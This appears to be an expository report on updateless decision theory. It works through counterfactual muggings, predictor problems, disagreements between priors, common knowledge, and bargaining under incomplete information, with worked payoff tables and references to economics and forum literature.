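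The post works through two formal cases using Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false. In both cases, the predictor fills B if it finds a proof that the agent takes only B. The agent looks for a proof that one of its choices leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and makes the first choice for which it finds one.

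In the first case, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, of any length, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. The agent's axioms let it prove that the predictor will find a proof that the agent takes only B exactly when the agent does take only B. It follows that taking only B yields $1,000,000 and that neither choice yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes only B and receives $1,000,000.

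The second case swaps these advantages, giving the agent more computing power and the predictor stronger axioms. The agent now searches all the proofs of Peano arithmetic, and the predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to the fixed length. Since the predictor's search is finite, the agent can reproduce it step by step. If B were full, the agent would prove that taking both yields $1,001,000, and if B is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000. It takes both in either case, so the predictor proves that it will and leaves B empty. A commenter noted that this agent doesn't know whether the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that it is right to take both. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking only B leads to nothing and never finds a proof that it leads to $1,000,000.

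The prediction depends on the agent's choice, as the hitchhiker's arrival in the city does, so the predictor could not take it into account when making it. The agent may do the calculation, but under the counterparty rule it sets the result aside when it picks a policy. It has four policies to compare:

| Policy after calculating the prediction | Predictions that would come true | Result |
|---|---|---|
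| Take only B, whatever the prediction | B only | $1,000,000 |
| Take both, whatever the prediction | Both | $1,000 |
| Take only B if it is full, and both if it is empty | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000, depending on which prediction the predictor settles on |
| Take both if B is full, and only B if it is empty | Neither | $0, if a predictor without a proof leaves B empty |

Only the first policy guarantees the $1,000,000. After choosing it, the agent can look at the prediction without harm, and is then in the same position as someone facing the transparent boxes.

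Demski's method gives the same result if the agent picks its policy in a run short enough for the predictor to reproduce, because the predictor can then see the policy directly. An agent that thinks for too long before choosing learns the digit in the mugging, and here it learns the prediction. In both cases, the run should be limited to the predictor's computing power, though in Agent Simulates Predictor, unlike in the mugging, the agent itself gets the gain.

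Some readers doubted that the problem is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent decides and not on how it reaches the decision. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* asks whether this one qualifies, since the predictor can follow an agent's reasoning only if it is simple enough. One answer was to imagine a long series of such problems in which the predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices. An agent that reliably takes only B would eventually find it full, whatever its source code, so only its policy would matter.

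The same discussion includes a bargaining game between a human and a machine that can simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human, who knows only that the machine is a very good predictor, writes 9, expecting it to write 1. An updateless machine does write 1, so the weaker party gets $9. Whether the machine should have insisted on more depends on why the human wrote 9. If the human would have written 9 against any machine, no policy could have earned the machine more than $1. If the human wrote 9 because this machine is known to give way, the machine should choose a policy of writing 5 even when it predicts a 9, so that a human who understood this would also write 5.

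## When the agent and the counterparty assign different probabilities

In the cases so far, the agent and the counterparty differed in what they had seen or could calculate. Two parties can also have the same evidence but disagree about how likely it makes an outcome. The counterparty rule can't remove this kind of disagreement, because the agent has no extra facts to set aside.

### Evidence and odds

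MBlume's *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks which probability to use when Omega relies on something with less clear odds than a fair coin. An urn holds a red or a blue marble. If it is red, Omega gives 1,000 units of value to anyone who would have handed over 1,000 units if it had been blue. You have studied the urn for years, and your probability estimate has gone up and down. Omega also shows you past prices from a market in which people bet on the colour.

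Because the stakes are equal, a policy of paying is worth 2,000p − 1,000, where p is the probability of red. Suppose the market price implied a 60% chance of red when Omega adopted its terms, later evidence lowered that to 20%, and the marble turned out to be blue. (Figures here and below are worked out for this report unless a source is named.) Under the counterparty rule, you set aside the marble's color and the later evidence. If you agree with the market's earlier price, paying is worth 200. If you think the traders misread their evidence and that it made red only 45% likely, paying is worth −100. You can undo the fall from 60% to 20% by forgetting the new information that caused it, but the gap between 60% and 45% would remain because it is a disagreement about the same evidence.

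This kind of disagreement can't arise if you and the counterparty share a prior. Write P for your prior and Q for the counterparty's. If P and Q are the same, then for any world w in which the counterparty's information is c,

P(w | c) = P(w) / P(c) = Q(w) / Q(c) = Q(w | c).

If you and the counterparty have the same prior, your probabilities given what the counterparty knew (C) equal the counterparty's, however much more you know. Conditioning your own probabilities on C therefore differs from adopting the counterparty's probabilities only when your priors differ.

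Open disagreement about a probability is a sign that the agent and the counterparty have different priors. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that rational people with the same prior can't disagree about a probability once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Alonso and Câmara (2016) rely on this result in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* and suggest that priors may differ when people lack the experiments or historical records that would bring them to a consensus.

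### One mugging, two sets of odds

Suppose you and Omega have read the same survey of an unopened tomb. Omega thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it contains gold, and you think the chance is 0.001. Omega commits to paying you $10,000 if there is gold, provided you would have paid $100 if there were none. It opens the tomb, finds no gold and asks for the $100.

If p is the probability of gold, a policy of paying is worth

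p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100 = $10,100p − $100.

The policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 at Omega's odds and −$89.90 at yours. It breaks even at p = 100/10,100, or about 0.0099, so you would still be right to refuse if the true probability were nine times your estimate.

Under the counterparty rule, whether you pay depends on why you think the chance is 0.001. Suppose you once agreed with Omega on 0.5 and changed your mind because a villager told you that thieves had emptied the tomb. You then have information that Omega lacked, so you set it aside, return to 0.5 and pay. If you reached 0.001 by interpreting the survey itself, you have no extra information to set aside, so you refuse.

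Adopting the other side's odds would also make you bet badly. A commenter on Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out that an ordinary bet is a sort of counterfactual mugging, because you agree to pay on one outcome in return for being paid on the other. Someone betting to make money will only want bets that are bad for you by their odds. If you valued bets by their odds, you would turn all of these down, even when your odds were right. You would also accept ruinous bets from anyone who sincerely held absurd beliefs that made the bets look good for you.

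### Consistency with your own prior

Demski and a commenter disagreed about this in the exchange under *Two Types of Updatelessness* mentioned earlier. In the commenter's example, Omega would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, provided you would have paid $1 otherwise. (The second prime is 3.) The commenter wanted the agent to reason about how Omega chose that fact, without pretending to be ignorant of primes. But the agent would have to forget that this process led to the question in front of it, and the commenter didn't know how to do that or how far back to go.

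Demski replied that using Omega's beliefs gives up the reason for choosing updatelessly. The aim is reflective consistency, meaning that an agent has no reason to replace its own way of deciding. An agent that picks its policy from its own prior is reflectively consistent because it already does what it would have arranged in advance. In the tomb case, you would have refused beforehand to sign a promise to pay, because you valued it at −$89.90. If you switched to Omega's odds when it asked you to pay, you would break with your earlier plan, just as someone does who refuses to pay after a fair coin. Demski accepted that an agent using Omega's odds would pay in every mugging, but thought some muggings are bad deals.

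He then had second thoughts, because Omega might imagine a copy of you with a different prior from yours. In a changed version of the tomb case, you were 99.9% sure of gold, and there is gold. To decide whether to pay you, Omega imagines you at an empty tomb, but gives this copy a prior that made an empty tomb 99.9% likely. By the copy's odds, paying loses $89.90 on average, so it refuses and you don't get the $10,000, even though you would have wanted it to pay.

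Demski called this problem unfair, since no way of deciding does well if Omega can edit your mind as it likes. You might want to change your way of deciding before you met such an Omega, but you might also want to change it if Omega threatened everything you hold dear, and neither wish shows that you reason badly. Demski proposed that an agent is reflectively inconsistent if it regrets decisions that will follow from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation. By this test, it is fair for Omega to show a copy of you evidence that you expect you might see, but unfair to give the copy a different prior.

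He ended by suggesting that you might bargain with the altered copy. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether it will pay on gold and ask on an empty tomb, or the reverse. You are almost certain of gold and the copy is almost certain of an empty tomb, so we can round both to certainty. If Omega pays on gold, you get $10,000 as long as the copy would pay when asked. If it asks on gold, it asks you for $100, and the copy believes that its $10,000 depends on your answer. You each gain $4,950 on average if both of you would pay, and nothing if neither would.

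Whatever the copy does, you save $50 on average by refusing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Demski thought that an updateless agent that bargains well with agents like itself would cooperate here. But if Omega always asks for money when the outcome you think likely occurs, and pays when the one you think unlikely occurs, the copy has nothing to offer you, so Demski's argument still favours refusing.

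The commenter then agreed that you probably shouldn't pay over the second prime unless Omega edits the imagined copy drastically. They now thought the hard part was understanding an Omega that reasons about false mathematics, more than designing the agent.

### The counterparty's beliefs as a forecast

An agent that keeps its full prior can still use the counterparty's beliefs to predict how the counterparty will respond, while weighting the results by its own probabilities.

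The hitchhiker who might fall ill is a simple example. Suppose the trip costs the driver $985, you think you have a 1% chance of falling ill, and he thinks it is 3%. If your policy is to pay the $1,000 unless you are ill, he expects $970 and leaves you in the desert. You need his 3% to foresee this, because at your 1% he would expect $990 and take you. Committing to pay even if you are ill is therefore the better policy. But his opinion doesn't make you more likely to need the medicine, so you value that policy using your own 1% and get $994,000, as before.

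Economists use the same division in models of persuasion, in which one party chooses what another learns. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. Its benefit to his agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and his effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. She can run a public pilot test first, and both agree on how likely each test result is for each possible benefit.

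| Test | His effort after the result | Average effort by her odds | Average effort by his odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Reveals the exact benefit | 1, 1.5 or 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5 | 1.5 if it is, 1.83 if not | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The last test is the best for her. If it rules out 1.5, he is left with 1 and 2 and thinks 2 is five times as likely, so his effort rises to 1.83. She thinks this result has a 90% chance, and he thinks it has a 60% chance. She expects an average effort of 0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.8.

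The politician finds this test only by using the bureaucrat's beliefs to predict his effort and her own to predict the result. If she used his odds for both, every test would come out at 1.7, and if she used hers, 1.1. The parallel with Omega is limited because the bureaucrat reacts to a published result and doesn't need to predict what the politician would do later.

Alonso and Câmara also show that you can use the other party's probabilities without changing your choice if you multiply the value of each outcome by your probability for the state divided by theirs. In the tomb case, this turns the $10,000 prize into $10,000 × 0.001/0.5 = $20, and the $100 payment into $100 × 0.999/0.5 = $199.80. At Omega's even odds, paying is then worth ½ × $20 − ½ × $199.80 = −$89.90, the same as before. Someone who adopts Omega's probabilities without rescaling the dollar amounts is in effect choosing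 for a person with different values. Alonso and Câmara caution that the rescaled values are often hard to interpret.

### Whether a prior can be wrong

If only the product of probability and value affects your choices, a prior may not be a belief at all. Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considers whether all possible worlds are real and your prior measures how much you care about each. He leaned towards this view because every starting prior seems arbitrary, and people are allowed to have arbitrary values. On this view, your 0.001 means that you care very little about worlds where the tomb contains gold, and you have no more reason to adopt Omega's 0.5 than any of its other preferences.

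One reader objected that you might as well care only about worlds where everything goes your way. Someone replied that you don't care only about those worlds, so claiming to would misdescribe your prior, which you can't choose even though it is subjective.

Dai has also doubted that priors are merely subjective. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (Dai 2010) discusses the universal prior, which gives more weight to worlds that a short computer program can generate. Dai thinks this prior is likely to be wrong or incomplete, and that if it is wrong, that seems to be an objective fact, independent of how human minds work. An agent built to follow the prior could never discover the mistake. Dai's intuition is that such an agent would be defective, though he asks how anyone could tell.

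If there are correct priors, Demski's reply to the commenter shows only that an agent using its own prior is consistent, and that prior could still be wrong. Omega's odds would also become relevant to yours. Suppose you assign probability k to Omega having judged the survey correctly and 1 − k to you having judged it correctly. Your estimate of the chance of gold becomes 0.5k + 0.001(1 − k), which passes the break-even point once k is above about 1.8%. You can use this estimate under the counterparty rule, because Omega knew its own odds when it adopted the terms. If priors are purely subjective, Omega's odds should change yours only if you think they reflect something about tombs, such as experience with similar ones.

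A standard for priors would also help with strange possibilities. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a case in which you once gave a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward people whose policy on Earth is to refuse counterfactual muggings. You are now on Earth, and Omega asks for $100 at the original stakes. If the lizards' reward was worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent refuses, even though it can see that there are no lizards. An agent that considers that Omega also knew this was Earth ignores Lizard World and pays. But because the lizards' reward depends on what you do on Earth, the counterparty rule no longer gives the same answer as full policy choice.

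A commenter asked why a reasonable prior wouldn't give such beings a low probability. If you had given Lizard World a one-in-a-million chance, you would refuse only if the reward were at least about $4.95 billion. Demski replied that updateless agents have more trouble with such possibilities because agents that update can learn that they were wrong about them.

He also argues that accuracy alone can't be the standard for a prior. Omega's coin landed tails, so the most accurate prior for that toss would have given tails a probability of 1, and an updateless agent with that prior would refuse to pay. Anyone who says that even odds were the correct prior therefore needs a standard other than accuracy.

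## Several parties who know different things

To apply the counterparty rule, you have to know what the counterparty knew. So far the agent has usually known this, and has faced one counterparty at a time. The rule becomes harder to use when the counterparty's knowledge is hidden, when two counterparties respond to the same act, or when each side of a bargain has private facts. (The numbers below are worked out here unless a source is named.)

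### A counterparty whose knowledge is hidden

A dealer draws one of three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3, with equal probability. She tells you only whether it is the 3, and she tells a predictor only whether it is the 1. If it isn't the 3, she asks you for $100. If it is the 3, she gives you $260, provided the predictor expected you to pay if told it wasn't the 3.

Suppose you hear that the card isn't the 3. You can't tell whether it's the 1 or the 2, but the predictor knows something different in each case.

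| Card | What the predictor knows | Value of paying from there | What you and the predictor both know | Value of paying from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is the 1 | −$100 | It is the 1 or the 2 | −$100 |
| 2 | It is the 2 or the 3 | +$80 | Nothing about the card | +$20 |

If you judge from what the predictor knows, you should refuse when the card is the 1 and pay when it is the 2, but you don't know which of the two it is. Using only facts that you both know doesn't solve this problem. When the card is the 1, you both know that it isn't the 3, so you may use that fact and should refuse. When the card is the 2, the predictor doesn't know that it isn't the 3, so you should set that fact aside and pay.

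Another approach is to average over what the predictor might know, using the odds from before the draw. The chance that the predictor would be told "not the 1" was then two thirds, so the average is ⅓ × −$100 + ⅔ × $80 = +$20. This is the value of the policy under the full prior, and you should pay. If you instead treat the 1 and the 2 as equally likely, the average is ½ × −$100 + ½ × $80 = −$10, and you would refuse. This is a mistake because the even odds already rely on your knowledge that the card isn't the 3.

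### Mutual and common knowledge

Something is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. If a student then says aloud that the instructor will be late, it becomes common knowledge, because everyone now knows that the others know, and so on.

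When the card is the 1, you and the predictor both know it isn't the 3, so that fact is mutual knowledge. But it isn't common knowledge, because you don't know that the predictor knows it. For all you know, the card is the 2, in which case the predictor couldn't rule out the 3.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge, and its theorem about disagreement relies on that definition. A convenient way to find what is common knowledge is to start from the true state, add every state that one of the parties can't tell apart from it, and repeat from each new state until there are no more to add. Something is common knowledge if it holds in all of these states. You can't tell the 1 from the 2, and the predictor can't tell the 2 from the 3, so all three cards can be reached from any of them, and nothing about the card is common knowledge.

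If you judge from common knowledge, you judge from the same position whether the card is the 1 or the 2. This holds in general because everyone in a group can tell what is common knowledge among them. They usually can't tell what is mutual knowledge, as *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) points out. Here, that position is complete ignorance of the card, so the rule becomes full updatelessness.

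Choosing a policy from common knowledge is also safe. The proof that the counterparty rule agrees with full policy choice assumed that the agent knows what the counterparty knew. You can drop that assumption if you group the worlds by what is common knowledge, because each party's information then belongs to exactly one group. Your choices in one group therefore don't affect what happens in another, as long as the other conditions hold.

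When the parties know different things, very little may be common knowledge. Suppose there are 100 cards. You learn whether the card is in the pair 1–2, 3–4, and so on up to 99–100. The predictor learns whether it is the 1, in one of the pairs 2–3, 4–5, and so on up to 98–99, or the 100. You each know the number to within one. But you can't tell 1 from 2, the predictor can't tell 2 from 3, you can't tell 3 from 4, and so on up to 100, so nothing about the card's number is common knowledge.

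Common knowledge can also take a lot of computation to work out. *Solving Common-Payoff Games* describes a shortcut for games with hidden information, in which researchers use only public knowledge, the part of common knowledge that someone has openly announced. Like rewinding past W in the envelope game, this shortcut doesn't change your choice, but it leaves you more policies to compare.

Treating something as common knowledge when it is only nearly so is more dangerous. Suppose the dealer draws the 1 with a 49.5% chance, the 2 with 1% and the 3 with 49.5%. When you hear that the card isn't the 3, you are 98% sure that it is the 1, and if it is, the predictor knows it. If you treated this as certain, you would refuse to pay. But a policy of paying is worth 0.495 × $260 − 0.505 × $100 = $78.20, because the $260 for the 3 still depends on whether you would pay on hearing that the card isn't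 the 3.

### Two counterparties and one act

Suppose Omega committed, before tossing a fair coin, to pay $300 on heads to anyone who would pay it $100 on tails. The coin landed tails. A collector saw this before he made any plans, and he will take more money from anyone he expects to pay Omega. If the coin had landed heads, he would have taken nothing from anyone. You know all of this, and Omega asks you for the $100.

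Omega did not know how the coin would land, so from its position paying is worth ½ × $300 − ½ × $100 = +$100, leaving the collector out. The collector did know, so from his position paying simply costs you money. The rule tells you to pay Omega and to refuse because of the collector, but you can only do one of these. You have to put both into one sum. If S is the further sum, a policy of paying is worth

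½ × $300 − ½ × ($100 + S) = $100 − S/2.

| Further sum (S) | Omega's deal alone, from Omega's position | Paying, from the collector's position | Both together, before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | +$100 | −$250 | +$25 |
| $250 | +$100 | −$350 | −$25 |

So you should pay if the collector takes $150 and refuse if he takes $250. The point of indifference is $200.

The sum weighs a payment you get only on heads against charges you pay only on tails, so it needs a probability for heads. You can't use the collector's probability, which is zero given what the collector knows. You can't use Omega's estimate either, for the reasons given in the last section, so the probability has to come from your own prior.

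In this case the collector knew everything Omega knew and more. You can then take the position of the less informed party, use your own probabilities, and count both parties' responses from there. This doesn't work if each party knows something the other doesn't.

Suppose someone tosses a copper coin and a silver coin, and you see both. One sponsor sees only the copper coin and another sees only the silver one. If both land tails, you can choose to pay $100. If only the copper coin lands tails, the copper sponsor gives you $80, provided he expected that you would pay if both landed tails. If only the silver coin lands tails, the silver sponsor gives you $80 on the same condition.

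Both coins land tails. From the copper sponsor's position, the silver coin might have landed heads, so paying is worth ½ × $80 − ½ × $100 = −$10. From the silver sponsor's position it is also worth −$10. Both calculations tell you to refuse, yet the policy of paying was worth

¼ × $80 + ¼ × $80 − ¼ × $100 = +$15

before the tosses. Each sponsor's position leaves out the other's reward, because the silver sponsor pays only when the copper coin lands heads, which the copper sponsor knows did not happen. One payment of $100 earns you both rewards, so you should pay.

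You couldn't have calculated this sum from the sponsors' combined knowledge, because it depends on your prior for the two coins together. Each sponsor may know that his own coin is fair and have no view on whether the coins tend to land alike. Suppose you think they do, and give two tails a 40% chance and each mixed result a 10% chance. Each coin is still fair on its own, but paying is now worth $8 + $8 − $40 = −$24.

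### A pact between the strong and the weak

In these examples only the predictor, or the sponsors, responded to what they expected. In a bargain, each party may be the other's counterparty.

Ada and Ben run neighbouring farms. Each has an even chance of a strong or a weak year, independently of the other, and knows only how their own year went. They consider a pact under which, if one has a strong year and the other a weak one, the strong one sends grain to the weak one. The sender loses 30 and the receiver gains 60, since grain matters more to someone who is short of it. Neither can force the other to comply, but each is good at predicting what the other would do, and neither will send grain to someone who wouldn't have done the same. The pact's value to Ada depends on what she knows when she evaluates it.

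| What Ada judges from | Value of the pact to Ada |
|---|---|
| Nothing about either farm | ¼ × 60 − ¼ × 30 = +7.5 |
| She is strong | ½ × −30 = −15 |
| She is weak | ½ × 60 = +30 |
| Ben is strong | ½ × 60 = +30 |
| Ben is weak | ½ × −30 = −15 |

If Ada updates on having had a strong year, she will refuse to join. Under the counterparty rule, she ignores her own year, because Ben doesn't know it, and considers only what he does know, how his own year went. She should then join if his year was strong and refuse if it was weak. But she doesn't know which it was, so she can't apply the rule. Even if she could find out, the rule would be a bad one, because Ben needs her grain only in a weak year, which is when she would refuse to send it.

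The only common knowledge between Ada and Ben is the odds and the terms. Given only those, the pact is worth 7.5 to each, so both should join. Ada would get the same answer by averaging the last two rows, because her own year tells her nothing about Ben's. If their years tended to be alike, she would have to use the odds she had before learning about her own, as with the three cards.

### Ex ante and interim efficiency

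Economists have studied this conflict since at least the 1980s. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ partly in the stage at which they judge people's welfare. At the ex ante stage, nobody has learned any private facts. At the interim stage, each person knows only their own. An arrangement is efficient at a given stage if no alternative would then be judged better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. The interim test counts the strong Ada and the weak Ada as two people, so an alternative must be at least as good for both to count as better.

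Having no pact is inefficient ex ante, because the pact raises each farmer's expected payoff by 7.5. But each option passes the interim test against the other, because a strong farmer would lose 15 by joining the pact and a weak farmer would lose 30 by giving it up. The interim test therefore can't be used to choose between them.

Holmstrom and Myerson also give an example of a rule that is efficient among those that give people reason to be truthful, but that everyone might still vote to reject. Ada and Ben would also need a reason to be truthful if neither could check how the other's year had gone, because each would otherwise always report a weak year. Crawford's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (1985) reformulates Holmstrom and Myerson's work and examines the limits of contracts as a way to reach efficient outcomes, particularly how private information interacts with the timing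 of people's commitments.

Some agreements are good for every party even after each has learned its own facts. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) gives the example of a laptop maker and a chip supplier dividing a profit. Only the supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, and only the maker knows whether its other components will be old or new. Each thinks the other is equally likely to have old or new hardware. If the maker's components are old, the profit is $12 million with either chip. If they are new, it is $9 million with an old chip and $15 million with a new one. Everyone will be able to see the hardware by the time they divide the money. The maker cares only about its average profit, while the supplier dislikes risk, and its utility is the square root of what it gets.

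They could agree on any of three contracts:

| Contract | What a supplier with an old chip gets | What a supplier with a new chip gets |
|---|---|---|
| One third of whatever the profit is | $4 million or $3 million | $4 million or $5 million |
| Roger Myerson's solution | $3.5 million | $4.5 million |
| John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's solution | $4 million | $4 million |

The maker expects $8 million on average under all three, whether its components are old or new. Whichever chip it has, the supplier does better under Myerson's solution than with one third of the profit, because it gets the same average without the risk. So the parties can agree to this change without forgetting anything.

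Moving from Myerson's solution to Harsanyi and Selten's is like joining the farmers' pact. A supplier who didn't yet know which chip it would have should prefer a sure $4 million to even odds of $3.5 million and $4.5 million, a difference worth about $16,000 to it. But a supplier who knows that its chip is new loses $500,000 by switching. Under the counterparty rule, the supplier ignores which chip it has, because the maker doesn't know, and accepts the $4 million. It doesn't need to know what components the maker has, because neither solution makes its payment depend on them. The rule therefore gives a clear answer here, even though both sides have private information.

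In de Clippel and colleagues' model, each side proposes a contract and then either accepts the other's terms or insists on its own, at the risk of no deal. As that risk shrinks, their efficient agreements approach Myerson's solution, and the model rules out Harsanyi and Selten's. Each side already knows its own hardware when it bargains, so a supplier with a new chip has no reason to give anything up to insure against having an old one.

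### Cooperation without meeting

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies these ideas to parties who can never meet or communicate. If the universe is very large, it may contain many civilisations whose members reason much as we do but have other goals. The proposal is for each to give some weight to the others' goals, because its choice to do so is evidence that similar agents are choosing the same. Treutlein models this as a bargain in which each party knows its own "type", which covers its values and circumstances, but has only probabilities for the others' types.

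He computes the value of a bargain at the interim stage, after each party has learned its own type, because this lets the parties have different beliefs about who else exists. Whether they ought to update on their own type in principle is a question he leaves open. If they do, a type that thinks the other types are rare has little to gain from them. In one of his examples, two types can each spend resources on both types' goals, with returns that grow as the square root of what they spend. If each type thinks that half of the others are of the other type, the best symmetric bargain gives each 41% more than no bargain. If each thinks that only a quarter are, the gain falls to about 5%. (These two figures are worked out here from his assumptions.)

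In that example both types gain equally, so it doesn't matter whether they judge before or after learning their type. The farmers' pact is lopsided, so the strong type would block it at the interim stage, just as the tails side blocked Nesov's deal in Demski's bargain between hypotheses. A better pact might avoid this. If the weak farmer could later repay the strong one with something worth 40 to both of them, the strong farmer would gain 10 and the weak one 20, and neither would have to set anything aside.

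Treutlein's bargaining solution, which he adapts from Harsanyi and Selten, maximises the product of the types' interim gains, with each gain raised to the power of that type's prior probability. With these weights, relabelling one type as two identical ones doesn't change the result. The weights also seem fair ex ante, since a type with a higher prior probability can expect to occupy more of the universe.

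The model assumes that all parties share a prior and that the whole setup is common knowledge. Treutlein calls these assumptions unrealistic, at least for cooperation among humans. He suggests that later work could replace common knowledge with common p-belief, which means that everyone assigns a fact a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. The example with the rare 2 shows one danger of weakening the assumption this way, because a very unlikely state can still connect your choice to a large reward.

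### Treating shared knowledge as an agent

In forum discussions of updatelessness, one commenter proposed thinking of common knowledge as an agent. When you set some of your knowledge aside, you in effect let an agent who knows less decide for you, so choosing what to set aside means choosing whose decisions to follow. You and another party could both follow an agent who knows only what is common knowledge between you. That agent would choose one policy for both of you, and each of you would carry out your part using your private information.

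Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, consider a team of controllers who have a single goal, some information in common and some of their own. They imagine a coordinator who knows only the common information and gives each controller a "prescription", a rule for turning private information into an action. They prove that the team can do exactly as well with the coordinator as without one.

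Using a coordinator also reduces the number of comparisons. In their example, two controllers share one signal with two possible values, and each also has a private signal with two possible values and a choice of two actions. Each controller can see four combinations of signals, so it has 16 strategies, and there are 256 pairs of strategies to compare. A coordinator has only 16 pairs of prescriptions to compare for each value of the shared signal, or 32 in total. It can treat each value separately because the total cost splits into one part for each value of the common information, which is also why the counterparty rule agrees with full policy choice. If the controllers have no information in common, the coordinator evaluates prescriptions using the unconditional prior, which is full updatelessness.

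*Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* (2018) uses a similar "fictitious common agent" for players with separate interests. The common agent sees the moves everyone has seen and gives each player a rule for turning private information into a next move. Any set of strategies the players could use is equivalent to some policy of the common agent. But when the players want different things, this equivalence doesn't determine which policy the common agent should choose.

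The farmers avoid this problem only because their positions are symmetric. Suppose Ada has a strong year 80% of the time and Ben still has one 50% of the time. She then sends grain in 40% of years and receives it in 10%, so the pact is worth 0.1 × 60 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 to her and 0.4 × 60 − 0.1 × 30 = +21 to Ben. A shared agent that maximised their total would tell both to join, but Ada would be better off without the pact, even before either knew how their year had gone. If Ben paid her 10 in advance, she would gain 4 and he would gain 11. The farmers can therefore judge the pact from their common knowledge, but they still have to bargain over what the shared agent should aim at.

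They also need a reason to think the other will follow it. When the commenter described the shared agent as a kind of contract, another participant asked how you could know that a large and inscrutable party would keep its side and not laugh at you for keeping yours. The reply was that you only have to follow the contract, which should itself allow for how many others are likely to follow it.

That reply is enough only if the contract makes the allowance correctly. Suppose Ada can't judge Ben after all, and he keeps the pact with probability k and otherwise takes grain and never sends any. Keeping the pact is then worth ¼ × 60k − ¼ × 30 = 15k − 7.5 to her, so under a good contract she would join only if k is above one half. If she can recognise a cheat and refuse to send him grain, the pact is worth 7.5k, and she should join however small k is. Treutlein reaches a related conclusion about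 his distant civilisations, for whom doubting that a type will cooperate has the same effect as thinking that type less common.

It may also be impossible to reach full agreement without common knowledge of each other's strategies. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) considers two agents who start with the values 0 and 1 and have to agree on one, so that the choice becomes common knowledge. Even if their starting values are common knowledge, one agent's choice can't become common knowledge unless that agent's strategy already is. Ada and Ben don't need full agreement in this sense, because each gains from the pact as long as the other is likely enough to keep it.

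## Counterparties who choose what to know

Ada and Ben don't know how each other's harvests went because neither can see the other's farm. A counterparty can also choose to stay ignorant, and an agent that follows the counterparty rule can end up rewarding it for doing so. (Figures without a source are worked out here.)

In the game of Chicken, two people drive towards each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Alice and Carl have the following payoffs, with Alice's first.

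| | Carl swerves | Carl dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Alice dares | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Carl can predict Alice's whole policy. He moves first, and she sees his move before making her own. She has four policies, and he makes his best move against whichever one he predicts.

| Alice's policy | Carl's best move | Alice gets | Carl gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare whatever he does | Swerve | 3 | 1 |
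| Do the same as he does | Swerve | 2 | 2 |
| Do the opposite of what he does | Dare | 1 | 3 |
| Swerve whatever he does | Dare | 1 | 3 |

Alice should dare whatever Carl does. Carl's move depends on his prediction of hers, just as the hitchhiker's arrival in the city depends on the driver's prediction. Under the counterparty rule, she therefore ignores his move and would dare even if she saw him dare. Carl foresees this and swerves.

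Now suppose Carl refuses to predict Alice and dares. He can't respond to a policy he knows nothing about, so Alice can treat his move as fixed. Under the rule, she swerves and gets 1, because daring would get her 0. Carl gets 3, although he would have got only 1 if he had predicted her. Alice has the same reason not to predict Carl, and if they both dare without predicting each other, they both get 0.

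Choosing whether to look is itself a game of Chicken. If Alice and Carl would both swerve after looking at each other, then refusing to look has the same payoffs as daring, and looking has the same payoffs as swerving. If both look equally often and neither can gain by changing how often they look, each refuses to look half the time. They then crash in a quarter of their games and get an average payoff of 1.5 each, compared with 2 if both always looked.

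### Ignorance in the laboratory

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people see the advantage of choosing not to see another player's move. Players A and B each demanded part of 100 points, and got what they demanded if the demands came to 100 or less. Otherwise both got nothing. A went first, but B decided beforehand whether to see A's demand. If B has chosen to look, A can demand 99 points and leave B to choose between 1 point and nothing. If B has chosen not to look, the obvious demand for both is 50.

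When A knew what B had decided, an average of 70.7% of B players over 15 rounds chose not to look. The share rose from below 40% at first to above 85% towards the end, as many players learned not to look. When A didn't know what B had decided, only 18.2% chose not to look.

Carl also needs Alice to know that he didn't look. Suppose she sees him dare but can't tell whether he looked. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he would have swerved if he had looked, so he can't have looked, and under the rule she may swerve. But if she would swerve for that reason, he would have foreseen it and dared if he had looked, so she can no longer infer from his daring whether he looked.

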